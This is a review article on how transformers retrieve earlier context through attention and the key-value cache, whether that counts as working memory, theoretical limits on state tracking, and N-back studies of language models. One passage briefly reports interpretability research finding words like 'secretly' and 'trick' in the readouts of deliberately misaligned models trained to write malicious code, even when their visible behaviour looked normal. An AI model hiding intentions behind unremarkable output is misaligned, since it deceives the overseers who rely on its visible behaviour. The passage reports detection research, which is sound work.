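# Attention over the context and internal working memory in language models

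## How a transformer reaches earlier text, and what working memory means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, software picks one and adds it to the passage, and the process repeats. Most such models are transformers, an architecture from 2017 in which an operation called attention gives the computation at one point in the text access to what the network computed at earlier points. In psychology, working memory is the system that keeps a small amount of information available while a person works with it, such as a carried digit in mental arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything that should be called working memory. The question is difficult because attention already makes so much earlier information available. A model that correctly answers a question about something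 a page back may have kept the information in an internal state, or may have retrieved it from the earlier text when the question came.

Suppose a user tells a model to think of oranges while it copies an unrelated sentence, then asks what it was thinking of, and the model answers "oranges". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that tested the first half of this scenario. Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to "concentrate on citrus fruits" while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then inspected its activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) in the middle of the word "crookedly". They used the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of the words that such activations, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to say at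 that point or later. "Orange" topped the list over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. In the last layers, the list switched to the rest of "crookedly".

The readout supports the claim that a representation of oranges was present at that one point in the copying, but it doesn't show how the representation came to be there. It is therefore weaker evidence than the natural description, that the model kept oranges in mind while doing something else, would require. The model's answer to the user's question also adds less evidence than one might expect, because the word "oranges" is still in the instruction, where the model can access it when the question arrives. Other possible explanations depend on what a transformer stores and how information moves inside it.

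### Positions, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (for Sonnet 4.5, "ook" and "edly" are two of the tokens in "crookedly"). The context is the whole sequence of tokens that the model has received or written so far, including any hidden reasoning text that is still present. Each place in the sequence is a position, and the model computes a separate stack of activations for each position, one layer after another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models from Meta, the smallest of which has about 8 billion weights and 32 layers.

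The residual stream runs up through the stack. It is a vector (4,096 numbers long in that model) that begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. It also compares the stream's dimensions to memory, because what a layer writes there stays until a later layer removes it.

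This memory carries information across layers, not across the text. The stream at "ook" begins at the first layer and ends at the last, where the model converts it into scores for the next token. The stream at "edly" starts from the encoding of the token "edly", not from that final vector, so it contains information about oranges only if some mechanism adds it.

### Attention and the key-value cache

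Attention is what brings them. In the definition that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave when they introduced the transformer, every position produces three vectors by multiplying its residual stream with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. For the current position t, the layer takes the dot product of the query with the key of each position i up to and including t, and turns these scores into weights with the softmax function. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

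$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax becomes insensitive to small changes during training. The weights are positive and sum to one. Suppose there are only three positions, with scaled scores of 4 for "oranges" in the instruction, 1 for "painting" and 1 for "hung". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so "oranges" gets about 91 per cent of the weight and the other two get about 4.5 per cent each. The output is then mostly the value vector from "oranges", and the layer adds a transformed version of this output to the residual stream at the current position.

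A position's key determines how strongly it matches a given query, and its value determines what it contributes once it matches. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions to read from is separable from what the operation reads there and writes at the destination. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel (32 in the smallest Llama 3), and each head has its own matrices. A mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so attention only works backwards.

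Because of that mask, later tokens have no effect on the keys and values at an earlier position. Software can therefore compute them once and keep them, and this store is the key-value cache. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey, give its size as a product: two (for keys and values) times the number of layers, the number of key-value heads, the length of each vector and the number of tokens. In the smallest Llama 3 model groups of four query heads share one key-value head, which leaves 8 of these per layer, and each vector has 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. One token then takes up

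2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers,

and 1,000 tokens take up about 65 million. At two bytes per number that is 131 megabytes. A context of 128,000 tokens needs some 8.4 billion numbers, about as many as the model has weights.

Everything in the cache follows from the text and the weights, so deleting it and running the model again over the same tokens would produce the same keys and values, apart from rounding. But the cache holds much information that the text doesn't state. In the actual experiment, the instruction mentioned citrus fruits but never oranges, so the network computed "orange", and later positions may be able to read it from the cached keys and values. The source position of a piece of information is the position where it first appears, whether as a word or as the result of a computation.

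The model uses only a small part of this store at each step, but little of it goes permanently unused. Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026) found in *RefineKV* that an average query places 90 per cent of its attention weight on 17.6 per cent of the cache, but that these entries differ between queries and together cover 96.4 per cent of it. A substantial gap between the two figures remained when they excluded the 64 most recent tokens before each query, so attention to nearby tokens does not fully explain it. Attention weights do not show whether a heavily weighted position is the source of the information or a later position that holds a copy.

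### What can pass from one position to another

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Vaswani and colleagues apply the feed-forward network to each position separately and identically, so it can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a model with no layers between input and output. It can predict the next token only from the present one, because nothing moves information over from other tokens.

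Inside a standard transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. The only other link is outside the network, where the token the model emits becomes its next input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the cache gains 65,536 numbers at every position.

This fact makes "attention or memory?" a badly posed question. If the model does keep a representation of oranges active throughout the copying, it uses attention to do so. A better question is which positions the information travels through.

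In direct retrieval, the current position attends straight to the source. At "ook", an attention head matches the instruction and retrieves the citrus content. The same thing happens independently at "wall". When the user's question arrives, the model attends to the instruction again and uses nothing from "ook" or "wall", so removing every trace of oranges during the copying would not change the reply.

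In relay, information moves by copying. The position of "painting" copies the information about oranges from the instruction, the position of "hung" copies it from "painting", and the next position copies it from "hung". The question at the end reads the latest copy. The activity during the copying matters here because the answer depends on an unbroken chain. Attention in a given layer can only read what lower layers have written, so each hop takes at least one layer, and a chain in a 32-layer model can have at most 32 hops. In a mixed case, a model might copy the instruction's content once, say to the full stop at its end, and have all later positions read it from there.

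The Jacobian lens would show "orange" at "ook" in all of these cases, as would any other method that reads what is represented at a single position.

Direct retrieval and relay both differ from the carried state of a recurrent network, the dominant design before the transformer. A recurrent network computes a hidden state h at each step from the previous hidden state and the current input. It can't look back at past positions, so h must hold whatever the network will need later and preserve it through every update in between. If the instruction lies 200 tokens back, the information about oranges must survive some 200 updates, while attention can connect the two positions in a single operation at any distance. Tan and colleagues describe the difference in terms of coverage and addressability. The entire past can influence a fixed-size state, but the network can no longer pick out individual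 past tokens. A cache keeps each token available and grows with every one.

These statements hold for the standard transformer, but not every current language model is one. Tan and colleagues report growing use of hybrids, in which some layers use attention and others pass on a recurrent state. Jamba, for instance, has roughly one full-attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. Developers have not disclosed the design of some models, so outsiders cannot rule out from first principles that those models carry such a state.

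*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that attention reduces a model's need to maintain and propagate state, because the model can retrieve any representation from earlier in the context that a lower layer computed. The paper suggests that the contents at successive positions may therefore change more abruptly than human thoughts do over time. The argument is sound about what a transformer needs, but it doesn't show that trained models never relay information from position to position. A nearby copy may be useful, and training can produce relaying even when it isn't strictly necessary.

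### What psychologists mean by working memory

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, base their definition of working memory on two classic accounts. Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968) divided memory by duration into a sensory store that holds information for at most about two seconds, a short-term store that holds it for seconds, and a long-term store. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) emphasised the short-term store's role in maintaining and manipulating information during reasoning, comprehension and learning. Huang and colleagues therefore include processing and use in working memory, alongside storage. Accounts of this kind commonly describe a system that has limited capacity, maintains its contents over a short interval, can update them, and makes them available for the task at hand.

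The key-value cache matches this description in part. Queries can retrieve its contents, and the contents last because the stored numbers stay in place without any process to sustain them. Active maintenance, in which ongoing activity represents the information for as long as it is needed, is a stronger condition that the cache alone does not meet. The cache also fits poorly with updating, because a standard transformer appends a new entry at each position and never revises an old one. If the user says "lemons now, not oranges", the entries for "oranges" remain, and later computation has to give precedence to the newer ones. How far a transformer can keep a changing state up to date in this way is a question for theory. Human working memory holds few items and loses them within seconds, while the cache loses nothing until the context window is full or the software discards entries. The capacity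 limits that do exist are elsewhere in the model. The Jacobian lens, for example, finds on the order of tens of concepts active at any one position.

This match is only partial, and authors who agree on the mechanics use the words differently. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call transformer attention a "content-addressable working memory" and classify the cache as a short-term store that arises as a by-product of the computation. Tan and colleagues prefer the term "contextual memory" for all input-dependent information that remains available while a model processes a sequence, and exclude the trained weights from it. Huang and colleagues deny that models have human-like working memory at all. They argue that because a model can look back at earlier tokens, passing a test whose answer is in the context is no evidence that the model maintains an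 internal state.

The objection seems right, but the proposed alternative, a test in which the key information is nowhere in the context, does not distinguish between information missing from the text and information missing from the cache. After an instruction about citrus fruits, for example, "orange" may be in the cache without appearing in the text. A model that read it from the cache would be retrieving something it had computed earlier but never written down. Whether that counts as working memory depends on whether working memory requires continuous activity, which neuroscientists have not agreed on.

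### Three accounts of working memory in the brain

In the oldest account of working memory, neurons that represent an item keep firing through the delay between seeing it and using it, and the item is lost when the firing stops. This is literal active maintenance, and much of the talk about "holding something in mind" fits this account.

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed an alternative in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008). When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at its outgoing connections and briefly strengthens them. In their model, this strengthening can hold the memory, and firing is needed only to load the item, refresh it occasionally and read it out. The network can be quiet in between, so such accounts are called activity-silent. Wolff and colleagues looked for this kind of storage in people in *Dynamic Hidden States Underlying Working-Memory-Guided Behavior* (2017). During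 the delay, they flashed a neutral visual stimulus and recorded the brain's response with scalp electrodes. From that response they could decode what a participant was remembering, even an item that the participant was not attending to and that had left no detectable trace in the ongoing signal. This would be expected if the connections stored the item and the flash revealed their changed state. However, scalp recordings are coarse, so failing to find ongoing activity with them does not prove that there was none.

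Beukers and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2021, when they asked whether activity-silent working memory is simply episodic memory, the long-term store of particular events, such as what a person ate for breakfast. They argued that episodic memory could account for many of the findings attributed to silent synaptic storage. In their account, the brain records the item as an event, stops actively holding it, and retrieves it when the task requires it.

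The three accounts have different implications for a transformer. If working memory is sustained firing, then a cache that sits unread until the user asks the question is not working memory, and the nearest counterpart would be a representation of oranges that each position passes on to the next. On the activity-silent account, the cache looks much more like working memory. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this comparison and mentions a known mathematical relationship between attention and synaptic memory mechanisms. However, synaptic traces of this kind fade quickly, whereas cached keys and values do not. If Beukers and colleagues are right, some of what passes for working memory in people is also retrieval on demand, so the objection that a language model only looked something up would be weaker than it first appears.

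The question about oranges is still an empirical one, because experiments can in principle establish whether the model reads the instruction directly or relays its content. The definition of working memory determines only what to call the result. Researchers studying working memory in language models therefore need to specify whether an experiment tests capacity, maintenance, updating or use, since evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

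### Where a recurring representation can come from

Suppose the Jacobian lens shows "orange" at "painting", "ook" and "wall", so that the representation recurs throughout the copied sentence. Four sources could produce this pattern.

Each position may be reading the text or the cache directly. The instruction may contain the word itself, or it may contain only "citrus fruits", with the network arriving at "orange" anew each time. The recurrence would then come from repeating the same operation on an unchanged source, much as a person who checks the same shopping list five times will think of milk five times.

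Relay would give the same readout, but the representation at "wall" would then depend on the one at "ook". Removing the representation at "ook" should therefore weaken or eliminate the one at "wall", unless another route supplies it.

A model can have a carried state only if its architecture provides one. Recurrent and hybrid architectures do, but a standard transformer does not.

The remaining candidate is a trained disposition, a tendency stored in the weights that produces the same representation across many contexts without any memory of them. Researchers who applied the Jacobian lens to a model trained to write malicious code found "secretly" and "trick" among its readouts. In their experiments with deliberately misaligned models, such signatures appeared at the start of responses even when the visible behaviour was unremarkable. Words like "AI" and "assistant" also appeared there, regardless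 of the prompt. Finding such words throughout a long conversation doesn't by itself show that the model has carried a thought along, because the same words would appear in a conversation that had just begun.

A disposition alone does not explain why oranges appeared in the readout, because when the researchers left out the instruction over many trials of the same kind, the target concept appeared at a rate of about zero. A disposition may still explain part of the result. The instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits explains why a fruit appears in the readout at all, but it does not favour oranges over lemons, and that preference presumably comes from the weights.

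## What theory says about storing and updating information between tokens

Software can rebuild a transformer's key-value cache from the text. This doesn't show that the transformer has no memory beyond that text, because a recurrent network's hidden state can be rebuilt from the text too.

### The cache as a function of the text

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define a transformer's computation layer by layer. In simplified form, with h for the residual stream, t for the position and ℓ for the layer, their definition is

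$$h_t^{0} = e(x_t, t), \qquad h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}\big)$$

Here e maps a token and its position to a vector, and F is the whole layer, including attention and the feed-forward network. At layer 0, the vector at position t depends only on the token there. Suppose that at some layer the vector at every position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The next layer computes its vector at position t only from the vectors at positions 1 to t, so that vector depends only on tokens 1 to t. By induction, this holds at every layer. Keys and values are these vectors multiplied by fixed matrices, so every cached key and value also depends only on the tokens up to its position.

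Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the forward computation is deterministic, and that randomness enters when the software samples a token from the probabilities the network computed. That token is then added to the text. Two runs that reach the same text through different random draws therefore have the same cache, apart from small rounding differences that can arise when numbers are added in a different order.

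A model therefore can't privately choose between oranges and lemons at random and store the choice in its cache. Suppose someone reruns the final answer 100 times from identical text and gets "oranges" 70 times and "lemons" 30 times. The cache was the same in every run, so it cannot have contained a choice that fixed the answer.

The derivation assumes fixed weights and no outside interference. An experimenter can put something into the cache that the text doesn't determine by overwriting an activation, and some of the most informative experiments do this.

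### Recurrent networks meet the same condition

Write f for the rule by which a recurrent network updates its hidden state. If the rule is deterministic and the initial state is fixed, substituting each state into the next gives

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) = f\big(f(\dots f(h_0, x_1) \dots, x_{t-1}), x_t\big)$$

so its state, too, is a function of tokens 1 to t. Anyone who deletes the state and reruns the text gets it back. If being recoverable from the text disqualified something as memory, recurrent networks would have none, and the carried state is the clearest case of memory that neural networks offer.

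One can write a transformer in recurrent form by treating the entire cache as its state. For each token, the network computes new entries from the old cache and the token, then adds them to the cache. Unlike a recurrent network, which rewrites a state of fixed size, a transformer only appends to its state, which grows with each token.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe the practical consequence: a recurrent network has to select information as it arrives, while a transformer can often postpone the selection until it needs the information. They give the example of the latch problem from the 1990s, in which a network must hold on to one bit from early in a sequence over a long gap. This problem was a large part of the motivation for the LSTM, a recurrent design built to retain information for longer. For a transformer it is trivial, because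 attention can go back and fetch the bit. (Mozer and colleagues call this kind of retrieval "working memory", which is close to the opposite of how Huang and colleagues use the term.)

The latch problem tests only whether information is still available. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) argues that evaluations have to distinguish retaining information from composing a series of operations on it. A transformer's layers become a constraint when it has to compose operations.

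### Why a repeatedly updated state climbs the layers

Each hop in a relay costs at least one layer, and the same goes for updates, because later positions can read a value first computed at layer ℓ only from layer ℓ+1 upwards. Suppose the model tracks some state by updating it once per token, so that each new state depends on the previous one and the current token. If the previous state first appears at layer m(t−1) of its position, then

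$$m(t) \ge m(t-1) + 1$$

A 32-layer model can update its state at most 32 times in a row. After the last layer, the state can only be used to predict a token.

This gives a partial test for relay. If "orange" first appears at the same layer at "painting", "ook" and "wall", then "wall" can't have first received it from "ook", because the copy there appeared one layer too late. Each position must have received it from a source at a lower layer, such as the instruction itself or a single copy that they all share. However, the test depends on detecting the first appearance, and the Jacobian lens gives noisy, largely uninterpretable readouts in roughly the first third of the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states explicitly that the information sharing it documents happens within a single feedforward pass, with no loop back to lower layers.

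The movement of information up through the layers also matters long before it reaches the last one. Mozer and colleagues discuss a story in which Fred takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues, whom they cite, found that the representation of "bank" in Google's Gemma 2 9B was ambiguous in shallow layers and settled on the river bank only in deeper ones. If it settles at the sixth layer, the first five layers at every later position cannot use the resolved meaning. In one dialogue from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash advised on footwear for the riverside and then said that the bank very probably had a cash machine. This is a single transcript, and Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

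### Flipping a switch 64 times

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a light switch as its simplest example of tracking a state. Each token is either "flip" or "leave", and the task is to say whether the light is on at the end. For example, the input might have 64 tokens, with the light off at the start.

The obvious method keeps a running answer and updates it at each token. For 64 tokens, that takes 64 sequential steps, so a 32-layer transformer that performs one step per layer can complete only half of them.

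Instead of going through 64 tokens in order, the network can first work out the combined effect of tokens 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, and so on, which leaves 32 results. Combining those in pairs leaves 16, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. This takes 6 rounds, because 2 to the power of 6 is 64. In a transformer, each round takes one layer, and every position can run the procedure at once. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives the rule that at layer ℓ, each position combines its own result with the result from 2^(ℓ−1) positions back. At position 64, layer 1 covers tokens 63 and 64, layer 2 covers 61 to 64, layer 3 covers 57 to 64, and layer 6 covers all 64 tokens.

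After layer 6, every position holds the correct state of the switch at that point in the sequence. The model computed the state at position 64 by combining the state after token 32 with the net effect of tokens 33 to 64, without using the state at position 63. A researcher who decoded the activations would still find the correct state at every position, just as if the model had updated it token by token.

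This particular task can be done with even fewer layers, and their number doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over all positions can output the fraction of tokens that are "flip", say 37/64, and a few more layers can compute that 37 is odd. However, the numbers must be precise enough to distinguish 37/64 from 38/64.

### When shortcuts exist

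The tree works because the effects of successive tokens combine associatively. "Flip, then leave" has the same effect as "flip", so the network can summarise a stretch of text without knowing whether the light was on at the start. Every finite-state system has this property. A table can represent each token by listing the next state for each current state, and applying two tables in succession is equivalent to applying a single table of the same size. For example, if each token reorders five objects in a row, there are 120 possible rearrangements, and any sequence of them is equivalent to one of the 120.

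Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this into a general construction. For any finite-state system and any length n, they show that a transformer with

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers can track it. For 64 tokens that is 4 × 6 + 5 = 29 layers, so the task fits into a 32-layer model however the states behave. An 80-layer model would reach 2 to the power of 18, or about 262,000 tokens. (The paper's introduction has larger figures, 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, which one gets by leaving out the rounding up.)

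Counting needs only a fixed number of layers, but it requires more than associativity. It works for the switch because only the number of flips matters, not their order. Li and colleagues show that it also works for three objects, since the parity of the swaps and a count modulo 3 together determine the arrangement. The arrangement of five objects can't be reduced to counts in this way.

The complexity results concern what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute as the text grows longer. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. Earlier proofs, on which Merrill and colleagues build, place fixed-depth transformers within TC⁰. The class NC¹ allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five permuted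 objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, which includes evaluating logical formulas and simulating any finite-state machine. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects over sequences of every length. Merrill and colleagues show the same for tracking a chess position from moves that give only the starting and target squares.

This limit is weaker than it may sound, partly because it rests on the widely held conjecture that the two classes differ. The theorem also assumes that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the length, that the model answers without writing anything first, and that it must be right on every input. Most importantly, the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. Kolaitis and Sengupta call this a useful abstraction, since real context windows have a fixed maximum. Up to any such maximum, the construction with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ +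 5 layers applies. Longer sequences of hard updates therefore seem to need deeper models, though how deep depends on the solution that training finds.

Merrill and Sabharwal measured this by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers on permutations of five objects (only the even ones, which are just as hard). They recorded the furthest token at which each model was still at least 95 per cent accurate. The best models fitted the line

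$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

where d is the number of layers. Doubling the length costs about five layers, and the line puts 64 tokens at 13 layers. Adding width instead of depth helped far less. The fit supports the idea that trained models do something tree-like, because step-by-step updating would cost one layer for each additional token.

However, training may not always find the shortest method. Merrill and colleagues also tested a task in which order matters but which constant-depth circuits can solve, and their transformers still needed more layers for longer sequences. Either transformers can't express a constant-depth solution or training fails to find it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

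Carrying a state between tokens does not guarantee step-by-step updating. S4 and Mamba are state-space models, a family of recurrent designs in which each new state is a linear function of the old one. Merrill and colleagues prove that both fall within TC⁰, like transformers, because their linear updates can be rewritten as a weighted sum over all past inputs and computed in parallel rather than in order. A classic recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, which prevents this rewriting. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, a single-layer recurrent network learned to track five objects over sequences of every length tested.

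### What trained transformers do

To find out which method models learn, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the arrangement of three or five objects after each permutation in a sequence of 100. They then trained simple classifiers to decode the arrangement from each layer, and overwrote activations to see which ones affected the final answer. If the model updates the arrangement step by step, each further layer should make one more position decodable, whereas if it uses the tree, the number of decodable positions should double with each layer.

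The number grew roughly exponentially. Some models matched the tree described above. Others first used attention heads that picked out the odd permutations to work out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, then filled in the rest with a tree. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

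The models were small and trained on an artificial task, and Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language. They also note that matching the pattern an algorithm predicts is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a model uses that algorithm. Still, the result is direct evidence against assuming that a transformer that reports the right state at every token must pass that state from one token to the next.

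### Writing the state down

Information gets from the top layer back to the bottom only through the emitted token, which enters at layer 0 of the next position. If the model writes "on" or "off" after each instruction, its input contains the current state, and it needs only a few layers to look up the next instruction and write the new state. The same few layers can repeat this 64 times, or 64,000 times if the context window is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal describe each such token as "a kind of recurrent state". A token holds only about 17 bits, but that is more than enough for the state of a switch (1 bit) or the order of five objects (7 bits).

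Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 theorems show that how much computational power a transformer gains by writing tokens depends on how many it writes for an input of length n. A number proportional to log n adds little, and their 2025 paper strengthens this result by showing that such models stay within TC⁰. With a number proportional to n, transformers can simulate every finite-state machine. With a polynomial number, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The positive results assume an idealised attention that splits its weight evenly among the best-matching positions, and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation step.

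In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that for any reasonable budget of at least n chain-of-thought steps, raising the budget to a slightly higher power (from n to n^1.01, for example) makes new problems solvable. The result applies to an idealised model. Unlike the limit on fixed-depth transformers, it doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, because it builds on a classical theorem about running time. The proof is by contradiction, so it doesn't identify a natural problem that needs the extra steps.

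These theoretical results concern what some setting of the weights could do. A trained model may write down a state and then fail to use it, as happened in a number-guessing game that Mozer and colleagues report. But when a written state does guide later steps, the model is updating information and passing it on in text that anyone can read. A written state is also the only kind that can differ between two runs of the same prompt, since sampling acts only on tokens.

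### The argument from depth and its limits

Mozer and colleagues argue that each new input pushes a feedforward model's evolving state deeper into the network, until the shallow layers can't access it and eventually no layers remain to update it. They consider written reasoning an inefficient workaround for tracking information that people track without effort, such as how two characters in a novel are related. They want architectures with real recurrence and provide a taxonomy of them. In their view, repeating the same layers doesn't solve the problem, because the state still moves deeper and the number of repetitions limits how far it can go.

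Their derivation is right for a state that the network updates one token at a time, but it is unclear how often a transformer has to work that way. Their paper lists several ways around it, including the tree and simple retrieval. It also notes that a state can have separate parts. If ten characters in a story each move four times without affecting one another, there are forty moves but no chain is longer than four updates. Many updates in ordinary text also simply replace what came before. When Anna goes to the kitchen, it no longer matters where she was, so attending to the latest sentence about Anna is enough. Some stories do contain updates that each depend on the outcome of the last, as when people trade coins without anyone saying which coin they hold, and such updates are common in computer code. The theorems don't establish how often ordinary text contains long chains of this kind,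 which is an empirical question.

Mozer and colleagues use a diagram adapted from a 1986 work by Rumelhart and colleagues to show that a recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward one. Stacking one copy of the network for each time step, so that each copy feeds the next, gives a feedforward network that computes exactly the same thing for as many steps as there are copies. A transformer can likewise reproduce a recurrent process step by step, up to its depth. If it combines the steps in a tree, it can match the outputs of a finite-state process for far longer. A recurrent network with a large enough state could also imitate a transformer's access to earlier tokens, by storing the last 1,000 tokens verbatim, at about 17,000 bits, and consulting them only when a question arrives.

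On inputs of bounded length, a network can produce the same answers by updating a state at every token, by combining partial results in a tree, or by searching the stored text at the end. A perfect score on a test within that length therefore doesn't show which method the network used, and making the test harder at the same length doesn't change this.

Failures on longer inputs are more informative, but also ambiguous. The models that Li and colleagues trained were perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then got worse abruptly, which could reflect too few layers or a lack of practice with longer inputs. But in the models that computed parity first, the parity of the answer stayed correct at longer lengths than the full answer did, while in the others both failed at the same length. Once the researchers had matched these error patterns to what they found in the activations,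 they could classify other models by behaviour alone.

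## Memory tests whose answer is in the text

Psychologists have used the N-back task since the 1950s, and several researchers have used it to argue that language models have a memory limit like the human one. A participant sees letters one at a time and says for each whether it matches the letter N places earlier. Take a 2-back task with the sequence

r, t, k, r, k.

The first two letters have no letter two places before them, and the first k has an r there, so the answer for all three is "no match". The second r is harder because there was an r three places back, but the letter two places back is t, so the answer is again "no match". A letter that repeats the current one at a nearby but wrong distance is called a lure. The last k is a true match.

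In the 2-back task, a person has to remember the last two letters in order and drop the older one whenever a new letter arrives. Most people can do this, but they typically do worse on the 3-back task. A transformer doesn't need to maintain such a list, because for each new letter it can use attention to retrieve the letter two positions back from the text.

### From falling scores to a capacity limit

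Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. For each N from 1 to 3 they sent it 50 sequences of 24 letters, one letter per message, with 8 matches and 16 non-matches in each sequence. A model that always answered "no match" would be right two thirds of the time, so they relied on a measure called sensitivity, or d′. It compares the hit rate (the share of true matches that the model reports) with the false-alarm rate (the share of non-matches that it calls matches):

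$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a hit rate of 69 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 31 per cent gives about 1. Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the N at which d′ falls to around 1. GPT-3.5's capacity was 3, close to the human figure. They suggested that the limit might come from the model's architecture, and that its memory mechanisms might resemble human ones in some respects.

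One of their results doesn't fit a simple limit on the number of items. In a spatial version of the task, the model had to compare the locations of an X in a grid. It did better when the grid was larger, even though N, and so the number of locations to keep track of, stayed the same. Gong and colleagues thought the locations might interfere with one another less in a larger grid.

Huang and colleagues' objection applies to this comparison with people, because the model can look back at the letters and people cannot. The model's low score therefore can't mean that the letters are no longer available to it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) show that models can store a list well and still do much worse on N-back. Their six open models repeated 50 digits in order with at least 99 per cent accuracy, while people typically manage about seven digits. On 3-back,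 the same models scored between 67 and 85 per cent, against roughly 75 per cent for people. When the models had to reverse a list of only 15 digits, their accuracy fell to between 0 and 83 per cent. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models, whose accuracy was nearly perfect when they repeated digits forwards but collapsed when they had to reverse them.

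### Losing the task

Some of the models that did badly on N-back were doing a different task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2025) gave the 2023 sequences to GPT-3.5 and seven open models. Each model had to name the letter N places back before judging whether it matched the current one, which showed what the model had retrieved. On 1-back, every model named the right letter. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named it 9 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 51 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 99 per cent.

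From the beginning of the sequence to the end, the Qwen model almost always named the letter one place back, as if the task were 1-back. Hu and Lewis then gave it a tutorial with sequences of only four letters and corrected it after each attempt. In ten attempts, it never got two in a row right. Remembering four letters takes little memory, so misunderstanding the task is a better explanation than limited memory.

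Gemma 2 27B, a model in the middle of the range, began with the right task but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. The researchers suspected that the model's own mistakes caused the drift, since these stay in the context and look like examples of how to answer. They tested this by filling in its earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more 1-back answers they filled in, the more strongly the model favoured 1-back afterwards.

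Llama 3.1 70B understood the task and could do it far beyond N = 3. At 10-back it named the right letter 57 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent after seeing worked examples of every task from 1-back to 10-back. Guessing among the 20 letters used would give 5 per cent. Scores also rose, even for the weakest models, when the answer format made the model write the state down by listing the N most recent letters each time. Hu and Lewis treat this as a different test because it permits a kind of rehearsal.

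Misunderstanding and drift explain only part of the human-like curve reported in 2023. The Llama model's retrieval still got worse as N grew, even though its choice of letters shows that it was following the task instructions.

### Imprecise attention or interference

Two explanations for the remaining errors have competed. On the precision account, attention fails to concentrate on the right letter. Suppose every one of K other positions has an attention score at least Δ below the target's (the target is the letter N places back). The softmax then gives the target a weight of at least

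$$\frac{1}{1 + K e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the target position's attention score is 3 points above each of the 23 others, the target gets 47 per cent of the weight. With a gap of 5 points, it gets 87 per cent. If neighbouring positions score almost as high as the target, their letters also affect the result, and a lure next to the target can trigger a false match.

This account goes back to *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* by Gong and Zhang (2024). They trained very small transformers on N-back, most of them with a single layer, a single attention head and no feed-forward network. As N grew, accuracy fell and the attention weights became more spread out, as measured by their entropy. This was only a correlation, and most of the versions with more heads or a second layer scored above 95 per cent. Gong and Zhang also warned against comparing such simple models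 directly with pretrained ones. Hu and Lewis found contrary evidence when they looked for heads that attend to the right source letter. The best head in Qwen 2 72B gave that letter 72 per cent of its attention on average, while no head in Llama 3.1 70B exceeded 9 per cent, even though Llama did the task better.

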